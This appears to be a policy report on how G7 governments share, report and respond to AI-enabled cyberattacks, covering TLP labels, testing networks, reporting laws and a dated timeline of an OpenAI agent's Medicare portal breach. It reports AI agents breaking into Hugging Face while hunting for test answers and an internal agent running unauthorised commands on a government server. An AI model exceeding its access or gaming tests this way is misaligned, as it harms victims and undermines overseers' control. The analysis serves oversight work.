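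The group's September 2025 statement on AI described how AI could help a bank defend itself, for example by noticing unusual activity on its network, and how attackers could use it to write convincing fraudulent messages or better malware. It also covered attacks on a bank's own AI systems through poisoned data or hidden instructions. It suggested that banks and their supervisors consider, among other things, how they oversee AI and whether their incident response plans account for it. The group said it was not setting guidance or regulatory expectations, and the statement gave supervisors no new information to exchange.

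In January 2026 the group published a roadmap for moving the financial sector to post-quantum cryptography. Since then, more senior officials have led the push on AI in finance. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors (2026) met in Paris on 18 May with the heads of several international bodies, including the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. This gives the finance track a way to reach regulators in countries outside the G7, which matters because payment systems can fail there too.

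A month later the leaders met at Evian. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to study how AI could help or harm the financial sector, and gave tasks to regulators and cybersecurity experts. The article also mentions a "trusted partners" scheme. The leaders thus divided the work among several groups of specialists before anyone suggested a high-level group to connect them. Their statement has more political weight than anything the digital track produced, but their call to share information was aimed at finance.

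A plausible reason for starting there is that banks already have supervisors that can demand information and know what to do with it. Several G7 countries have no comparable supervisor for AI developers, so a government that asked developers to share more would first have to decide who should receive the information.

The finance track has also come closest to holding exercises. After a meeting in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, though officials had not announced a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

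The Cyber Expert Group's members could tell one another which banks or payment services an attack had hit, and whether many banks relied on the same AI model or supplier. The second would be especially valuable because no single bank can see it. But supervisors usually hold this information under strict secrecy rules, and a central bank that could share it with another central bank might not be free to give it to a digital ministry in its own country.

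### The Ise-Shima Cyber Group and the foreign ministers

The leaders created this group at their 2016 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan, to coordinate policy on security and stability in cyberspace. Diplomats who handle cyber policy attend it to discuss how states should behave online, the subject of a declaration that the foreign ministers adopted in Lucca, Italy, in 2017. The group publishes little under its own name, so the best guide to the foreign ministries' views on AI in 2026 is the declaration that their ministers agreed in Paris on 9 and 10 November.

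The foreign ministers described the dangers of frontier models much as the digital ministers had. According to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026), they acknowledged the models' scientific and economic opportunities alongside the risk of misuse. They added crime and nuclear and explosive capabilities to the fields the digital ministers had listed in May, and specified that the malicious actors might be states.

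In another respect, the foreign ministers did not go as far as France had in October. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the passage covers misuse and does not mention unintended behaviour. That emphasis is natural for diplomats, who can protest to a hostile government or impose sanctions on it but have no obvious response when the source is an American company running a test.

The ministers planned to continue discussing frontier models through the Hiroshima AI Process and other forums. For satellites, they encouraged cooperation on sharing information about incidents and on exercises to practise restoring service, reasoning that satellite, undersea and land networks depend on one another. In 日本時事新聞's account, they did not recommend sharing incident information for AI, though one could make the same argument about frontier models, since companies in every G7 country rely on a handful of developers.

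The G7 also launched a new network with Brazil and South Korea to keep drug smugglers out of ports. A standing network that includes countries outside the G7 is close to what a warning system for AI cyberattacks would need, so the obstacle can't simply be that the G7 never sets up such networks.

The declaration has two passages on cyber matters that do not concern AI in particular. The G7 foreign ministers (2026) welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, which channels civilian cyber aid to Ukraine and which Italy currently chairs. They also repeated their concern about North Korea's cryptocurrency theft and cybercrime. Nippon.com's *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026) reported the statement on North Korea as a promise to cooperate.

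On the second day of the meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI required new coordination that included foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026). He seems to have meant the high-level group or something close to it. His remark also suggests that the idea had support in the French government beyond the digital ministry. But Barrot was speaking for the country that holds the presidency, and the text his colleagues adopted committed them only to more discussion.

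In an exchange about an AI cyberattack, diplomats could add a judgement about who was responsible. In an example from outside AI, the November declaration says the other ministers "recognized" the United Kingdom's conclusion that Iran was involved in an incident on 27 September at RAF Fairford, a British air base. The United Kingdom investigated, and the other members gave it political backing without having to repeat the work or fully endorse the result. The same procedure could work for an attack by a state that used an AI model. It would have been premature in the first days after the break-in at Hugging Face, before anyone had traced the source.

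### The documents in order

The table lists what each text contributes to sharing, reporting or response. The texts contribute least to reporting, and the closest they come is a common way to describe the parts of an AI system.

| Date | Body | Document | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cyber Expert Group | Statement on AI and cybersecurity | Response: prompts banks to include AI in their incident plans |
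| Mid-May 2026 | Cybersecurity Working Group | Minimum elements for an AI SBOM | Sharing and reporting: common terms for the parts of an AI system |
| 27 May | Cybersecurity Working Group | Declaration | Sharing: an aim of better information sharing among security agencies |
| 29 May | Digital ministers | Declaration | Sharing: talks on making risk assessments comparable |
| 15–17 June | Leaders | Evian statement | Sharing: a call for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to exchange information |
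| 20 October | French presidency, after the digital ministers' meeting | Chair's statement | Sharing: the need for a coordinated approach to risks and incidents. Response: the option of a high-level group |
| 9–10 November | Foreign ministers | Joint declaration | Sharing: continued discussion of frontier models, and cooperation on incident information for satellites |

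## Sharing information between governments

Most of the G7's 2026 texts on AI and cybersecurity call for more sharing without specifying what governments would share. For AI cyberattacks, four kinds of information matter most: technical signs of an attack, software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, results of tests on AI models, and accounts of how an AI agent misbehaved. Governments have good arrangements for exchanging technical signs of an attack but almost none for exchanging accounts of agents misbehaving.

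### What there is to share

The technical signs of an attack include the network addresses it came from, the fingerprints of malicious files and the credentials it stole. The victim or its security contractor usually has them first, and the national cybersecurity agency then collects them from many victims. Agencies routinely exchange them, often in a machine-readable format called STIX, so a filter in Italy can block an address minutes after the French agency sends it. Intelligence services sometimes have better information, taken from the attacker's own machines, but they are slower to share it because a precise address can reveal which systems they are monitoring.

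Technical signs of an attack go out of date quickly, since an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. They may also mean little until somebody compares two lists of them, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. An agency with both lists could have matched them without waiting for the companies to contact each other.

The first to know about an unrepaired software flaw is its finder, which may be a researcher, a security company or, increasingly, an AI developer that has run its model over other people's code. By convention, the finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, sometimes communicating through a cybersecurity agency. Every extra person who knows about the flaw could leak it, so an agency has good reason to tell its G7 counterparts late and to keep the message short. An intelligence service may also want to keep a flaw secret so that it can use it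 against its targets. The United States and the United Kingdom have published their procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, so their partners know that they won't hear about every one.

Developers are the first to have the results of tests on their models. A government AI institute can get its own results if the developer lets it test the model, which developers in most countries are free to refuse. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Allies would like to see those results, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) suggests that even the framework's rules are hard to obtain.

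Developers' own promises leave them a lot of discretion. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of the company's danger thresholds and posed a serious, uncontrolled risk to the public, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company would decide which governments are appropriate, and could easily leave out Italy or Canada.

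Accounts of an agent's misbehaviour are the hardest to get. The developer has the agent's logs and often a record of its reasoning, while the victim sees only what happened on its own machines. Hugging Face could describe the July attack in detail, but only OpenAI could explain that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, finds that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that agents broke into. GovAI also says that the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions.

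Governments also need to know why they want an account of an attack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing such a system, including its policy goal. A government that wants to stop an attack needs a few lines the same day, while one that wants safer models can wait a month for a detailed report. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after its agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Other developers could still learn from it, but it came too late to help anyone who might have been attacked in July.

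### How far a message may travel: the Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity agencies mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely the recipient may share them. A British government body devised it in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it and published the current version in August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
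|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, or who were in the meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender for permission. The invented message below shows how an agency might use several labels at once. Its heading carries the strictest label used in the text.

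> **TLP:AMBER+STRICT**
>
> From the French cybersecurity agency to its G7 counterparts, Saturday, 06:40 Paris time
>
> 1. (TLP:AMBER) Last night an AI agent entered the servers of a French hospital supplier through a poisoned dataset. We do not know who runs the agent.
> 2. (TLP:GREEN) Please block the two network addresses in the attached file and check your logs since Thursday for them.
> 3. (TLP:AMBER+STRICT) The agent used an unpatched flaw in a common file-loading library. The maker expects to release a patch on Monday.
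> 4. We can give the supplier's name by telephone, as TLP:RED.

The Italian agency could send the two addresses to security teams across Italy but couldn't post them on its website. It could tell the hospitals it serves about the poisoned dataset. It could tell only its own staff about the flaw until Paris agreed otherwise. Whoever took the telephone call couldn't share the supplier's name with anyone, including colleagues.

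The label on the flaw would also prohibit sharing it with Italy's digital ministry, which is a separate organisation. The high-level group that France listed as an option in October would face this problem constantly, because its members would come from different ministries. The simplest solution is for the G7 to agree in advance that the group is a permitted recipient, and for senders to say so in the message.

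TLP is a convention without legal force. A recipient who breaks it loses the sender's trust and perhaps future messages. TLP does not override freedom of information laws, and governments mark classified material separately. It also does not cover what recipients may do with the information. If an Italian analyst connected to one of the two addresses to see what was there, the attacker might notice and move. Some agencies, including France's, therefore use a companion set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol, which France could use to ask its counterparts to search their logs without connecting to the attacker's machines.

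### INAMES and its joint tests

The chair's statement pointed G7 members towards existing work, starting with INAMES. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

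The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name reflects a narrower purpose. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as having refocused on the science of testing.

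The members published two joint tests in 2025, after a first exercise in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the February test, which measured how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The July test is closer to the subject of the G7 talks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes how the same three countries led the exercise, which tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).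 The exercise aimed to find better ways to test agents, so it produced lessons about method more than warnings about particular models.

The participant lists for both tests include the other nine members but not the United States, whose companies build many of the models that worry the G7. The Americans have been more active in discussing standards, and their institute hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the institute, wrote that it "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but it suggests that partners shouldn't expect to receive American test results just because they belong to the network.

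In 2026 the network has mainly produced guidance. Members met in Seoul in July and completed their first document on good practice, written for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to choose a test, how to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, and how to make results comparable. Comparability matters when governments warn each other about a model. If one institute gives an agent an hour to break into a test network and another gives it a day, they may report opposite results about the same model. Members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents, but AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention a new joint test.

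INAMES would be a poor place to share secrets because it has members outside the G7 and publishes much of its work. The Canadian institute has argued that testers should be as open as possible about their tests, but with what it calls "selective disclosure", withholding details such as cyberattack datasets and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Governments that want to compare those details need a more private place to do so, which a G7 arrangement could provide.

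### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima framework asks companies about their practices. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the 11 actions in the code of conduct, grouped under seven themes that run from identifying risks to advancing human and global interests. A company needs about three to four hours to answer them, the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates, and should leave out anything confidential. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

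The questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the form, include whether a company uses incident reports to identify risks and how it shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse with others. Despite the word "reporting" in the title, none of the questions is about what incidents the company has had. A developer whose agent had broken into another company a week earlier could complete the whole form truthfully without mentioning the break-in.

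The OECD publishes the answers in full and expects a new report at least every 12 months. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff check that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. The G7 could build on one provision in the rules, under which the OECD may ask a company for an additional submission between its yearly reports and may remove a company that doesn't respond from its public list. The OECD could use that power to ask for an account after a serious incident, but the account would be public and so would probably omit the details that a security agency wanted most.

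The first version had attracted 19 reports by April 2025 and, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 25 by the end of that year. The new version had 31 by October 2026, all of them new reports submitted between June and September. Comparing 31 with 25 therefore gives a fairer picture of the growth in participation than comparing it with 19. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, so many had not yet reported.

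Version 2.0 also attracts a wider range of organisations, because the OECD redesigned it for small companies and for organisations that use AI without developing it. OECD (2026) lists pledges from OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also from the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. For a government interested in frontier models, which organisations take part matters far more than how many. Anthropic and Google are not on the May list, though either could have reported since.

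The reports can still help officials prepare. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those describe specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight examine the tools, data and connected systems that the model can reach, as well as the model itself. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in July through an internal software store, a weakness that a review of the model alone would have missed. The form also includes a question about whether a company accepts reports from outsiders, so an agency could use the answers to find out in advance whom to contact.

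The framework may also reduce duplicate paperwork. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA found that 80% of the version 2.0 questions concern matters that EU rules also cover. It found that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align at least partly with the EU rules. A company could therefore reuse much of its evidence, a modest example of the convergence that France wanted.

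France also named the OECD's working party on AI governance and three standards bodies. The OECD has published a common format for describing AI incidents, which would help a Canadian official compare a Japanese case with a French one. The standards bodies write requirements for secure AI systems. 春夏冬's list of the bodies named in the statement does not include FIRST, which maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, or OASIS, which publishes STIX. Cybersecurity agencies already use both tools, so the omission would matter only if digital ministries designed a new channel without consulting them.

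### Secrecy, company confidentiality and liability

Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without permission. If the United States tells Britain that a foreign state is using a particular AI tool, Britain can't tell Italy until the United States agrees. The usual remedy is a "tear line", where the service adds a less sensitive version that leaves out how it knows, and partners may circulate only that part. An Italian bank can then block an address without knowing which service discovered it. The method works well for technical signs but less well for claims about who is responsible, because ministers will want to see the evidence.

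Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States can already share information more privately through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. On 13 October, a week before the G7 digital ministers met, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security. They promised to improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They also plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do. The renewed partnership increases the risk that the four G7 members outside Five Eyes will get only reports with the sensitive details removed.

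Companies want test results kept confidential partly for commercial reasons. The results can reveal what an unreleased model does well, and an American developer might fear that a foreign government would pass them to a competitor in its own country. Officials can often avoid this problem by sharing the conclusion without the data. For example, a warning that a model can find flaws in hospital software without expert help is useful but gives a competitor very little.

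Governments will sometimes need more than that, which requires a legal basis. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information received under it, but allows them to exchange it with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The G7 could have Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiate those arrangements before the next incident, since a chair's statement can't replace them.

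Developers and victims also fear lawsuits. If an AI agent breaks into another company, that company could use the developer's frank account of the cause against it in court. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some legal protection to companies that share technical signs of an attack, but Congress gave it an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The law was also written for attacks by outsiders, and a developer might doubt that it covers a long explanation of its own model's behaviour.

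Removing the company's name from a report about a frontier model does little to hide who sent it, because only a few developers could have. A stronger option is to bar governments from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that submitted it. The objection is that companies could then avoid penalties by reporting their own misconduct. Aviation regulators limit that risk by excluding deliberate violations and crimes from similar protection. A G7 arrangement could do the same and still let victims sue using other evidence.

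### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Unequal access to the strongest models is harder to solve, because a partner without access cannot check a warning about a model or use the model to defend itself. The problem became acute in June 2026.

Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is designed to find flaws in computer code. Anthropic had given access to selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including health, communications, power and water providers, so that they could scan their own systems. The EU wanted access to study how the model might affect security. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that President Trump, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. According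 to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal.

The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic may have had no reliable way to tell them apart, since an email address does not show a user's nationality. Taken literally, the order also applied equally to a hostile hacker and to a British or Japanese official testing the model for a friendly government.

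The G7 leaders' summit opened at Evian three days later. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised the issue with the Americans, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, and the participants had evidently not settled which. A scheme for countries might have given Italy's cybersecurity agency a right to use Mythos, while one for companies might have covered a few Italian banks and left the agency out. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

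The leaders were still discussing the scheme on 17 June, the last day of the summit, according to techpartner.news's *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI as they hash out 'trusted partners' scheme* (2026). That day they also asked officials and experts to study frontier models, which would be easier with access to the models.

The restriction ended on 1 July, when the two models became available again after 19 days. That removed the immediate reason for a trusted partners scheme, and 春夏冬's account of the October chair's statement does not mention the idea, though governments may have continued to discuss it in private. The underlying problem remained. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

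If the United States won't share a model, it could share what the model finds. An American agency could scan software that hospitals in several countries use and report the flaws to each government. This works for widely used products, but Japan would have to hand over the code of any system that only its government runs. It may prefer to run a weaker model on its own machines. Hugging Face used such a model in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack log. But it was investigating a break-in that had already happened, and a weaker model is a worse substitute when the aim is to find a flaw before an attacker with a stronger model does.

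## Reporting an incident quickly

Governments can share only what has been reported to them, and none of the G7's 2026 texts sets a deadline for reporting incidents. To get rapid reporting of AI cyberattacks, the members would have to build on their existing laws. Most of those laws require the victim to report, but a few require the developer of the AI model to do so. The developer may know about a break-in weeks before the victim does if its own agent was responsible.

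### What victims must report

The table covers organisations that suffer an attack. Deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive, in force through national laws | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | National response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
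| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025 | A major incident affecting a firm's computer systems | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices |
| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), final rule awaiting approval | A serious incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
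| UK: Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, in force | A significant effect on an essential service | The sector's regulator | 72 hours |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 | Wider than the 2018 rules; includes incidents that could have a significant effect | The regulator and the NCSC | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 hours |
| Japan: personal information law, in force | A leak of personal data, including a suspected leak through an attack | Privacy regulator | Promptly, in practice three to five days; full report within 60 days for an attack |
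| Japan: cyber defence law of May 2025, reporting duties due to start by late November 2026 | An intrusion at a designated infrastructure operator | The responsible minister and the prime minister | Left to ministerial orders |
| Canada: private-sector privacy law, in force | A data breach with a real risk of significant harm | Privacy Commissioner | As soon as feasible |
| Canada: Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025 | An incident affecting a vital system at a designated operator | Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency | Left to regulations, with a maximum of 72 hours |

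NIS2 works through national laws, and some governments were slow to pass them. Germany's took effect in December 2025, more than a year late.

The largest gap is in the United States. CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the CIRCIA rule. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many of them already report to other bodies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

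These reporting duties apply whether or not the attacker used AI. This helps victims who can't tell, as Hugging Face couldn't in July, but it also means regulators can't count AI attacks separately.

### What developers and software makers must report

| Rule and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary, published in July 2025 | A serious incident involving the developer's model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
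| EU: Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | A flaw in a digital product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later |
| California: SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
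| New York: RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same as California's | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's lawmakers had AI cyberattacks in mind when they wrote SB 53, and mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in its preamble. The trigger for a report is nevertheless very narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of the following:

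- someone gets at a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

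A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that steals a few code repositories falls far below these thresholds. Only the item on deception requires no harm, but it applies only if the model deceives its own developer. An agent that broke into a hospital's systems and left a full record in the developer's logs could therefore fall outside the definition.

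New York adopted the same trigger, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, so its much shorter deadline will apply to the same rare events. Both states also require reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The European code comes closer to covering the break-ins of 2026, because it specifically includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Under the EU's AI Act, even companies that haven't signed must report serious incidents involving the most capable models "without undue delay". But the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an unreleased research model the developer never meant to sell.

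The Cyber Resilience Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. This clearly covers criminals directing an AI agent, but it is unclear whether it covers an agent that left a test environment on its own. A cautious manufacturer would report either case, since it would rarely know at first which one it was dealing with.

None of the British, Japanese or Canadian rules in the first table puts a duty on the developer of a model that breaks into somebody else's system. Davis Polk found no U.S. federal standard for reporting AI incidents that could substitute for New York's.

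### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website is a good test of these rules because most of the delays can be dated from documents tabled in Australia's parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the delays in order.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no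 evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the company began after the Hugging Face incident. At 2:42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day. They saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September and began to check the claim on Monday 14 September. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, according to Guardian reporting summarised in *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days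 after the email. The public learned of it on about 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to email the Australian government. The news then took nine days to reach the top of that government. Most of the criticism fell on OpenAI, which was responsible for about nine-tenths of the 92 days. But nine days is a long time to pass on an email within one government, especially when an intruder might still have access.

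The next table applies each rule as if it had covered Australia or OpenAI's dealings with Australia. Deadlines for developers run from 12 August. Deadlines for victims run from some point between 11 September, when Services Australia saw the email, and 15 September, when it confirmed the flaw.

| Rule | Would the breach have met the trigger? | Latest date for a first report | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
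| EU code of practice | Perhaps, if the breach was "serious" and the code covered an internal model | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | 15 August | New York's financial regulator |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California's emergency office |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, because OpenAI did not make the portal's software | None | None |
| NIS2 | Doubtful, because the portal kept working and no patient data leaked | 12 to 16 September | National response team |
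| CIRCIA | Uncertain, because the final rule is not public | 14 to 18 September | CISA |

Rules requiring victims to report would have made almost no difference. Services Australia told the signals agency on 15 September, and the strictest of these rules would have brought that forward by three days at most. The European code could have saved 24 days, but the report would have gone to Brussels, and Australia would have relied on an official there deciding to pass it on. New York's deadline would have saved 26 days if it had applied to this kind of break-in, but the report would have gone to a financial regulator there.

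A duty to notify the victim would have worked better than any of these. A developer that reasonably believes its model has entered another organisation's system without permission would have 72 hours to tell that organisation and its national cybersecurity agency. Services Australia would then have heard by 15 August. None of the rules on AI developers contains such a duty, perhaps because they were written with harm to the general public in mind, rather than harm to a specific organisation that could be notified.

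Even that would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay. Every deadline for developers starts at discovery, so a company that never reviews its agents' logs never has anything to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to look, and a strict deadline on its own could discourage other companies from looking. To shorten this part of the delay, a law would have to require developers to check what their agents do on the internet within days.

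OpenAI has since admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the same parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offered to help Australia develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

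### Choices in designing a report

#### The threshold

A law can require a report when harm has happened, when it could have happened, or when a safeguard has failed. Most of the triggers in California's law require actual harm. NIS2 also covers incidents that are "capable of" causing serious harm, which is more useful for warning others, because an incident that spares one victim could seriously harm the next.

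How sure a company must be before it reports matters just as much. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how New York's governor and legislators disagreed over this standard. The governor had proposed California's terms, which give a company 15 days and require it to report only incidents that have definitely happened. Legislators won a 72-hour limit that also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. "Reasonably believes" is the better standard for cyberattacks, because investigators can take weeks to prove a strong suspicion, which gives an attacker more time to act.

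California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in two ways. In the part of the law that protects certain employees who report safety problems, the theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property. For the company's own duty to report, the theft must lead to death or injury. An engineer on the safety team could therefore be dealing with a "critical safety incident" that their employer has no duty to report.

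#### First notice or full account

OpenAI said it waited until September because it wanted to complete its investigation and give Australian agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny notes that the company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Companies understandably want to avoid having to correct early mistakes in public, but the victim needs to know immediately which server to check and can get the full history later.

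European law requires reports in stages. In an early warning under NIS2, an organisation only has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. California allows developers to amend a report but doesn't require a short one first, and because they have 15 days to report, a lawyer has little reason to recommend sending anything early.

The first notice can be very brief. SB 53 lists four items for its form, and New York's law has the same four, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The entries below are invented and show what OpenAI could have written about the Medicare breach in August.

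| Item on the form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) |
| Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | *No accurate answer: nobody died or suffered injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion* |
| Short, plain description | An agent researching medical spending ran commands on an Australian government server without permission |
| Connected with internal use of a frontier model? | Yes |

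The question about internal use is useful because the answers would alert officials to trouble with models they have never seen. But the list doesn't ask for the victim's name or country, or whether the victim knows about the incident. A developer could add those details in a minute, and California would then know whom to call.

#### One recipient or several

A company with intruders on its network would much prefer to file one report rather than several. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies file the reports required by several laws through a single entry point run by ENISA.

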